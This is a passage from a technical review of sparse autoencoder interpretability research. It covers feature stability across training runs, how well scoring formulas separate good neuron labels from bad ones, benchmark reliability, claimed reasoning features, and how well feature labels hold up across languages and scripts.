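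An unstable feature may still reflect something the model represents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differ. For example, if a model represents something as a plane rather than a line, two SAEs might cover the plane with different sets of three directions. Both would reconstruct it well, and each would produce three features for a labelling model to name.

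The team checked that this could happen by building artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' labels mostly concerned spelling and punctuation, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

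Stability across SAE training runs also helps distinguish trained language models from untrained ones, which label scores failed to do for Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels could still get high detection scores. This is slightly surprising, because a feature for a single word ought to be easy to find again in another run. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each dictionary had only 16,384 features, so different runs may have learned features for different words.

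Few researchers have the compute to train dozens of SAEs on a large model. Lim and colleagues therefore tried to predict feature stability from one training run, using six simple statistics, and reached an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Matched features fired on largely the same tokens, so these were not just accidental matches with a neighbour. However, all the runs saw the training text in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match.

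Different training runs of an SAE may all miss the same features, so stability does not guarantee that an SAE has found everything. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three types recovered 7 to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, and the TopK type recovered 43%. Stable features in GPT-2 likewise fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, so a label for a rare feature may be especially likely to depend on the training run.

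A larger dictionary has room for rarer features, but Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then tested whether the feature fired on them. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 65,000 and a million features, features in larger dictionaries fired on a smaller share of the new texts on average. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 in one of the largest dictionaries, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts.

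## Whether the scores can tell good labels from bad ones

Labels for untrained networks can score well, so a high score does not show that a network has learned anything. Scores could still help pick the better of two labels for the same component. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked whether 18 scoring formulas can do this, and only five passed.

### One neuron, three labels

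The paper first puts the scores into a common form. Each input in a dataset has two numbers, the component's activation, a, and a value, c, which is 1 if the label is true of the input and 0 if it is not. A score is a formula that compares the a's with the c's across the dataset. Studies differ in the formula, the dataset, whether they compare whole inputs or single tokens, and whether c comes from a person, a language model or existing annotations.

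Evaluations from 19 studies fit this form, including some that look quite different. Many studies show raters the images that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, because the raters never see images that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

One of their examples of a typical error is the label "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. Suppose a collection of 10,000 texts includes 100 about dogs, and the neuron fires equally strongly on each of those 100. The label "animals" is true of 1,000 texts, including the 100 about dogs. Another label, "poodles", is true of only 50 texts, all of them about dogs.

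| Score | "dogs" | "animals" | "poodles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Inverse AUROC | 1 | 0.55 | 0.997 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Anyone who used "animals" to predict when the neuron fires would be wrong about nine animal texts in ten. These errors don't affect recall, and they barely lower balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions on texts where the neuron fires (100%) and on texts where it does not (9,000 of 9,900, or 91%). The 900 errors outnumber the neuron's firings nine to one, but they are a small share of the 9,900 texts where it does not fire.

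Precision and inverse AUROC have the opposite bias. Inverse AUROC is the chance that a text that fits the label activates the neuron more than a text that doesn't fit, with ties counting half. Both scores mark down "animals" but give "poodles" a perfect or near-perfect score. Only correlation and F1 clearly mark down both wrong labels.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into general tests. Both start from the list of c's for a neuron's correct label. The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s as before, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests.

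A score counted as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula passed if its score fell for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real components from vision and language models and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real components.

| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled | Result |
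|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse AUROC | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Correlation, half the inputs top-activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |

The other three that passed were cosine similarity, IoU and AUPRC. IoU is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the component, divided by the number that do at least one of these. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

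Most of the failures come from components that fire rarely. If a component fires on a share p of inputs and its label covers twice as many, balanced accuracy is

`1 − p ÷ (2 × (1 − p))`

At p = 10%, the overly broad label's score falls by 0.056. At 1% it falls by 0.005, and at 0.1% by 0.0005, which is too little to count as a fall. SAE features are meant to fire rarely, so such scores are least informative for them.

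Even a good formula can give a misleading score if the inputs are poorly chosen. If we calculate the correlation for "animals" on 25 of the dog texts and 25 random texts, only two or three of the random texts will be about other animals, and the correlation will be about 0.9 instead of 0.30. OpenAI's simulation score used a mixture of this kind, which helps explain how its best labels could have such low F1 in the later audit. Detection has a similar weakness when the non-activating texts are random. EleutherAI, the research group behind several of these methods, described a version with twenty non-activating texts. If these were random, fewer than two would be about animals, so the scoring model would make few mistakes even with the wrong label, "animals".

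Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories. This matters because real near misses are not random and might affect a score differently. A more serious limitation is that any noticeable fall in the score counts as a pass, so a formula can pass while hardly separating good labels from bad. Oikarinen and colleagues call the tests a necessary but not sufficient condition.

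They therefore added a second comparison, using components whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored many pairs of neurons and labels with each formula and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 means perfect separation and about 0 means guessing. Correlation had the highest result, at 0.88. On the mixture of top-activating and random inputs, correlation reached 0.66, about the same as recall. Precision, which had failed the first test, reached 0.80 in this one, close to F1 at 0.81, so a formula that cannot detect narrow labels may still be good at rejecting unrelated ones.

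Overall, the paper recommends correlation, cosine similarity or AUPRC, although adding a constant to every activation changes the cosine similarity. All three require a value of c for each input in a fair sample, which has to be very large if a label is true of only one input in a thousand.

### Pictures made to fit the label

Researchers can generate rare examples instead of searching for them. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) does this for neurons in image networks. It uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of whatever the label names, then compares the neuron's activations on those pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score, the inverse AUROC, is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations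 on photographs.

Kopf and colleagues tested the method on 50 output neurons in each of four networks. The true labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

A random label is much easier to reject than one that is almost right. Pictures of poodles should activate a dog neuron about as much as pictures of other dogs, so "poodles" would score as well as "dogs". Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing labels test for this reason.

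A stricter formula would not help by itself, because CoSy treats all the ordinary photographs as not fitting the label, even though some of them show dogs. A formula sensitive to missing labels would penalise the correct label too. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL, or having another model judge which of the real images fit the label.

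A label can also score low because the image generator draws it badly. The labelling method MILAN did little better than chance in CoSy, with average AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.65, and some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be understandable in the first place. That is a fair criticism of "similar patterns", but "white areas" may correctly describe what a neuron responds to.

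*LINE* (2026), which presents a new labelling method for vision neurons, still uses CoSy as a benchmark, with the same two scores. LINE's method also generates images of candidate concepts, as CoSy does, so the test resembles the method being tested.

### Paying people to check labels

People can judge whether real images fit a label, and they do not share the biases of the model that wrote it, but paying them is expensive. Checking one label against 50,000 images would cost about 600 dollars at the rates paid on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk in *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

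The other obstacle is that raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images show dogs, a rater with that error rate would mark 77 of them but also mark 2,277 images without dogs, so only 3% of the marked images would contain a dog. Taking the majority of three raters would still leave more than 1,300 false marks.

The paper addresses the first problem by favouring images that affect the correlation most. It uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, to get a rough value of c for every image. It then more often selects images for which both this value and the neuron's activation are far from average. Weighting each image to offset its chance of selection keeps the estimate of the correlation unbiased. This method reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold.

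For the second problem, the team used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the label was to fit. If the prior is 5% and three independent raters all say yes, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or 3.35, so the odds rise from 0.053 to about 1.98, a probability of 66%. With two yeses and one no, the probability is only 15%. In the better-performing version, SigLIP supplies a separate prior for each image. This cut the number of ratings needed to about a third.

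Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. A study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The team expected its estimated correlations to be off by about 20% on average. An earlier draft, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a rater error of 13% and a 150-fold saving, based on a trial with five neurons. The final figures come from a trial with ten neurons and twice as many images per neuron.

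The best labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. They came from Linear Explanations, an earlier method by two of the same researchers and the only one in the study designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two recent methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their reliance on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their labels too specific.

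SigLIP helped choose the winning labels and also supplied the prior for interpreting the ratings, which makes the ranking less reliable. When the team used the same prior for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over the second-placed method on each network was no longer statistically significant.

Before the human study, the team computed correlations with SigLIP alone. For three labelling methods, these correlations can be compared with CoSy's results for the same layer of ResNet-50, although the two studies used different sets of neurons.

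| Labelling method | Average AUROC in CoSy | Average correlation, with SigLIP judging the images |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.96 | 0.19 |

MILAN comes last on both scores. For the other two methods, the first column alone would suggest that they had almost solved the problem, while the second suggests that their labels account for little of what the neurons do. Both results can be true because a neuron can respond strongly to everything its label names and also to many other things, and CoSy hardly penalises those extra responses.

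Several human raters can therefore settle whether an image contains what a label names, if the label is clear. They are less reliable when the label is vague or requires expert knowledge. The paid raters' agreement in the main study was between 0.19 and 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when rating images for ten neurons with clear labels, so more careful raters and clearer labels would probably both help.

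Even perfect raters supply only c. If they see only top-activating inputs, their answers measure only recall. Raters also cannot tell what the network does with the neuron's activation from images, however many they see.

### Repeating the tests in SAEBench

Researchers also average label scores over many features to decide which SAE is better. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a detection score averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features, labelled from their top-activating examples.

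Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The mean was 0.839 and the standard deviation, s, was 0.004. For a comparison of two SAEs with one run each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

`2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s ≈ 0.016`

The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. By this measure, the label score is one of the steadier tests in SAEBench. Some others varied by more than 20% between runs.

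Scores for single labels are less steady than this average. Averaging 1,000 independent scores divides their random variation by √1000, or about 32, so if the average varies by 0.004, individual scores could vary by about 0.13.

Repeating the test on one SAE also leaves out the variation that comes from training. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, which differed in a single setting, three times each and recorded their scores at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with any confidence, and the label score was not among them. The variants may have been equally easy to label, since they differed so little. But researchers usually want to compare small changes like these, and for most measures, the random starting weights and the moment of measurement affected the scores more than the setting did.

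None of this shows whether a higher label score means a better SAE. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would also have low noise. To test validity, he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could calculate how well each SAE recovered those directions and compare this with its benchmark scores.

One SAEBench test measures whether removing a few features corrects a biased classifier. Its standard version varied by only about 4% between runs, but on the artificial data, an SAE that was perfect by construction scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

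The label score could not be checked in the same way, because the artificial activations are lists of numbers with no text for a labelling model to base a label on. Activations from a real language model come with text, but nobody knows which features an SAE trained on them should find.

Chanin also damaged a real SAE to see whether its label score would fall, using 200 features per run. Shuffling the decoder, so that each feature adds some other feature's direction to the reconstruction, left the score at 0.790. This is expected, because the labels describe only when a feature fires, and the encoder alone determines that. But the SAE's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 on a test of whether its features can change one fact about a city without changing others. An SAE can therefore have a high label score and still work poorly for interventions.

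Replacing the SAE's weights with random ones, while keeping the same number of features active, lowered the label score from 0.790 to 0.694. The score can therefore detect a random encoder, but 0.694 is a better baseline than zero for judging the original SAE. Paulo and Belrose argue that such scores combine how interpretable a feature is with how well one model writes labels and another applies them. A better labelling model could therefore raise the score without any change to the SAE.

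## Features labelled as reasoning

It is harder to check whether a text contains reasoning than whether it is about dogs, and harder still to separate the reasoning from the words people use when they reason. Several teams have reported SAE features that represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of candidate features and accepted none of them as reasoning features.

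### Selection by contrast

The usual way to find such features is contrastive selection. Researchers run a model on text with step-by-step reasoning and on text without it, and keep the features whose activations differ most. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 excerpts from worked solutions and 1,000 from general text, each cut to at most 64 tokens. They took a feature's highest activation in each excerpt and compared the two groups with Cohen's d:

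`d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on general text) ÷ pooled standard deviation`

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the main tests, the 100 features with the highest d averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, so they distinguish the two kinds of text. But worked solutions are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", and a feature that detects one of these words could also get a high d.

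Other teams used narrower contrasts. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the features of Pythia models on school mathematics problems with and without step-by-step prompting. Copying a few features from runs with this prompting into runs without it raised the probability of the answer.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They looked for words that appear much more often in R1's outputs than in reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten as signs of reasoning. They then scored each SAE feature by how much of its activation fell near those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, with a penalty for features that responded to only a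 few of the ten. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536 and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Galichin and colleagues then steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it generated text. Steering with one feature raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%. Steering with another lengthened the model's reasoning by 14 to 21% on three benchmarks. They took this as evidence that the features are causally linked to reasoning. They also reported that none of the 46 features had a close match in an SAE for the base model, the version of Llama before reasoning training.

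The AIME gain is four more problems solved. It is also the best result among features selected after the team tried all 46 on another benchmark, where nine improved accuracy by at least half a point and eight lowered it by up to four points. The main results compare steering only with no steering, and a random direction would have been a useful baseline. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that even adding random noise to the activations of a Llama model trained in the same way made it write "Wait" more often.

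### Inserting a few tokens

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire much more on reasoning than on other text, which is the only criterion that contrastive selection checks. It must not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To check the second, the team found the tokens and short phrases that most strongly activated each candidate feature. They inserted a few, typically three tokens, into 500 excerpts of general text and again used Cohen's d to compare the feature's activations with those on 500 unaltered excerpts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted the one with the largest effect.

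They ran this test in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset or the measure used to select candidates.

| Model | Configurations | Candidates with a large effect (d of at least 0.8) | Candidates with any effect (d of at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | 2 | 25–46% | 59–77% |
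| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 1–2% | 43–56% |
| Gemma 3 4B, other selection measures | 2 | 59–65% | 95–96% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45% to 90% of candidates activate after token insertion, covers the 14 configurations in the first three rows and includes small effects. Hardly any candidates in the two Gemma 2 models showed a large effect, so the conclusion that most candidates respond to superficial word patterns is much weaker for those models.

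Insertion can also raise activation without bringing it up to the level seen on reasoning text. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, it raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few strongly responding features probably account for much of the match in the means.

### Counterexamples in both directions

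In the 14 main configurations, insertion had a negligible effect on 364 candidates, and the team tested 248 of these further. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and strongest examples and asked what pattern the feature might detect. Gemini then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the original reasoning that avoided the pattern. The team used these counterexamples to reject labels, whereas Bills and colleagues had used counterexamples to revise them.

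A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original examples. A paraphrase also counted against it if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind and then gave a verdict.

Feature 4010 of Gemma 3 4B illustrates the whole procedure. It was among the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general text, and it activated most strongly on arithmetic problems about marbles, cookies and stamps. "Planning the steps of a calculation" would have been a plausible label. Inserting its top tokens into general text made little difference to its activation, so it moved to the next stage of testing.

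Gemini tested the hypothesis that the feature responded to the phrase "First, I need to" by writing texts that opened with it and went on to describe unlocking a front door, wiping a table and putting on a coat. The feature fired about as strongly on these texts as on the arithmetic. It hardly fired on a paraphrase that added two marbles to Olivia's seven and got nine without using the phrase. Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects the phrase and fires on the word "I" within it.

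This is good evidence against the reasoning label, but Gemini's replacement isn't quite right either. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations on "I" cannot depend on the words "need to", which come later. A text that began "First, I forgot my keys" would produce the same activation on "I".

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Another 126 features from the other eight configurations also failed this test. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

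The team also steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three features from one configuration. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues describe these as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is far below the baseline and below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so steering probably kept the model from giving usable answers.

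A test of three features at one strength cannot refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported for a different model. Ma and colleagues did test features from the same SAE, but they chose their own candidates by Cohen's d, and those candidates may not have included the 46 features.

### Why a sparse code might keep "wait"

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose the model's activations on reasoning text, h, have two parts:

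`h = a·v₁ + b·g`

The first part is a cue, such as "wait", which has size a and always points in the same direction, v₁. The second has a typical total size of b, but g spreads it at random over k − 1 other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. The SAE already has one feature for each direction and only has to set the activations, which it does by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. The best solution moves each activation towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its size was less than λ/2.

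Say a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so every activation shrinks by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy (its squared size). If the second part covers only four directions, each has a typical size of 0.5, and about half of the energy survives. If it covers 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.1. Most are then set to zero, and only about 1% of the energy survives. In general, the theorem says that the expected surviving energy is at most

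`b² × 2φ(u) ÷ u, where u = λ√(k − 1) ÷ (2b)`

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs.

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model represented "this plan needs revising" as a single direction, the same penalty would preserve that direction as easily as it preserves "wait". The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning, but only experiments can show whether language models represent reasoning this way. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational.

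### Is the test too strict?

Some of the texts that Gemini wrote as examples without reasoning seem to contain it. Feature 14872 fired on a text in which someone looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which many people would call practical reasoning. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. One of the examples for feature 491 plans an answer about the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection, so a planning feature should stay inactive on it. Gemini made these judgments itself, and the team had no known reasoning feature to confirm that a genuine one could pass.

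The paraphrases that keep the calculation are harder to dismiss. In one, someone divides 17 candies between two children and gets eight each, with one left over. Feature 14872 hardly responded to this text, though it had fired on a first-person version of the same problem. Gemini also found counterexamples quickly, needing no more than two rounds, or ten texts of each kind, for 75% of the features in the paper's count. Such cases may be rarer in ordinary text, since Gemini wrote these to contradict the label.

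Another limitation is that the excerpts are only 64 tokens long, which is seldom enough to include a mistake and its correction, so the selection may favour features that respond to how solutions begin. The models were also mostly reading solutions written by other models. A feature that fails to detect reasoning in a text might still contribute when the model solves a problem itself.

A cue word can also be part of how a model reasons. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that the average probability of a model beginning a new paragraph with "Wait" was 15.4% in correct solutions and 25.8% in incorrect ones, so the word carries some information about how the reasoning is going. Writing "wait" may also make a model more likely to check its work, because its output becomes part of its input.

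In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the SAE trained on two models at once to look for features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Amplifying features that raise it often just produced "WaitWait". Amplifying some of those that lower it made the model start over, express uncertainty or wrap up, though these examples all come from one problem. On 100 mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 81% without steering, between 79% and 84% when steered with each of three features, and 61% with a fourth.

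Features connected with "wait" can therefore affect the course of the reasoning, but "reflection" is not the right label for a feature that only makes the model write the word. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes steering a reasoning strategy from identifying the computation behind it. It can also be hard to separate reasoning from its form by intervening on features. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing a reasoning model's most active features consistently disrupted its mathematical formatting and the boxes around its final answers.

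A model may represent reasoning without having a single SAE feature for it, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Ward and colleagues subtracted a reasoning model's overall average activations from its average activations shortly before it backtracked. Adding the resulting direction made the model backtrack more. This worked even when they computed the direction from the base model's activations. That version did not directly raise the probability of "wait". The base model therefore already has something that reasoning training can use, even though Galichin and colleagues found none of their 46 features in it. But the direction was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, so "backtracking" would be a poor label for it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together.

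Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, offer more direct evidence. They averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. They selected one feature for backtracking and tested it on 100 new passages, from which a language model had removed cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The feature detected backtracking in 66% of these passages, compared with less than 5% for features from two SAEs trained on single tokens. The detection cutoff allowed false alarms on at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents.

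The gap probably exaggerates the advantage, because the rewriting also removed the words that the single-token features had fired on. The 66% is still good evidence that the model represents a change of plan independently of those words. But the passages were written for the test, so the result only concerns what the model recognises when it reads. The feature may have no role when the model revises its own work.

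### Good solutions against bad ones

Comparing good reasoning with bad is one way to try to avoid the problem of style, since both are attempts at a solution. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using solutions that had received a reward during reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on the activations that 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions produced in Llama 3.1 8B.

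The team selected features that separated good solutions from bad ones, then measured the separation on the same solutions, so a high score was likely. The selected features had a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means tight, well-separated clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. No feature in an SAE trained on ordinary text met the selection threshold.

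The good solutions were also more complete. Among them, 99% had a boxed final answer and all closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. Their median length was 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. A classifier using only a solution's length and whether it had a boxed answer and a closed reasoning section reached an AUROC of 0.70, without the model's activations. Nagilla and colleagues call this the solution-completeness confound and conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the model finished its answer.

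"Most" is probably too strong. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20, and a classifier that used the solutions' words still reached 0.83 after the team removed words related to answers and structure. So something other than completeness, such as reasoning quality, topic or style, may separate the groups. A more direct test would use only solutions with a boxed answer (about 990 good and 690 bad), match them for length, and check whether the same features still separate good from bad.

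## Labels that miss the same meaning in another script, language or wording

Studying the examples on which a feature fires can reveal false alarms, such as a "planning" feature that fires on the phrase "First, I need to". Misses, where a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, are harder to notice because those examples don't include them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looked for misses by changing a sentence's language, script or wording while keeping its meaning the same.

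Serbian is well suited to testing whether a feature responds to meaning or to script, because Serbs write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts Cyrillic to Latin without loss. A sentence can change script while every word stays the same, so a feature that represents diseases should fire on both versions of a sentence about a disease. The BERT study could not separate meaning from form in this way because its four collections differed in topic as well as style.

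### Three hundred sentences in four forms

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a set of professional translations, with about a third each from news, children's educational books and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Each of these four versions also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts.

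Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally, and corrected those that did not. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian. The lower Serbian figure matters little for the main results, which use the professional Serbian translations.

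The model was Gemma 3 27B, with public SAEs of 16,384 features per layer. The labels came from Neuronpedia, an online directory of features that researchers and auditors use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels for the main analysis, and a second set by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave much the same results.

For each text, Karne recorded which features fired on the last token. The Jaccard index measures how far two such sets, A and B, overlap:

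`J = features in both A and B ÷ features in A or B or both`

| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
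| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

In one middle layer, an average of 22 features fired on each text. Two texts with 22 features each have an index of 0.39 if they share about 12, and 0.13 if they share five. The English and Russian versions of a sentence therefore share many more features than chance would produce, which is good evidence that many features respond to something in the meaning. The index peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

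In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap between scripts. When they converted languages such as Hindi into Latin letters, the overlap with the original script was mostly below 0.3. But they counted only neurons and features that fire mainly on particular languages, which are the most likely to depend on script. Karne adds that models rarely encounter romanised text of this kind, whereas Serbs use both alphabets.

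### Misses by language and layer

To test the labels, Karne selected pairs of a feature and a sentence in which the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. A language model then removed features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left 1,072 to 2,236 pairs in each of the four layers with Neuronpedia labels. A pair counts as a miss if the feature does not fire on another version of the sentence.

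| Layer (of 62) | Missed in English paraphrase | Missed in Russian original | Missed in Serbian Latin | Missed in Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the features missed an average of 30% of the Serbian sentences, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. In layer 16, they missed Serbian sentences only 1.4 times as often as English paraphrases. The features did about equally well on the two Serbian scripts in layer 16, but the results differed more in deeper layers. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another, labelled "diseases and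 conditions", missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in Serbian Latin.

The pattern was similar in two smaller versions of Gemma 3. In the smallest, with a billion parameters, features in the deepest layer tested missed 54% of the Serbian sentences and 6% of the English paraphrases.

Karne's explanation is that features work best on the forms of language the model saw most often in training. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages in a large public archive, Russian for 6 to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. Miss rates rise as the forms become rarer, but four forms of text are too few to establish the cause. Karne suggests that deeper layers may specialise in common forms, which would explain the growth with depth, but has not tested this.

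### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The selection of features favours English. Karne chose features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which Claude had translated from the English paraphrase. The English paraphrase is therefore in the same language as one of the selection texts and close in wording to the other, so it should produce few misses. For this reason, Karne treats the gap between English and Serbian as an upper bound. Selecting features on Serbian texts and testing them on English ones would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

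Another limitation is that Karne reads only the last token, which is often a full stop, and so can miss features that fire on earlier words. For example, Karne counts a miss for a feature labelled "mice" on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence that mentions diabetic mice, but the feature may still have fired on the Cyrillic word for mice. Karne also tried taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the overlap between texts was then close to 1 whatever their content.

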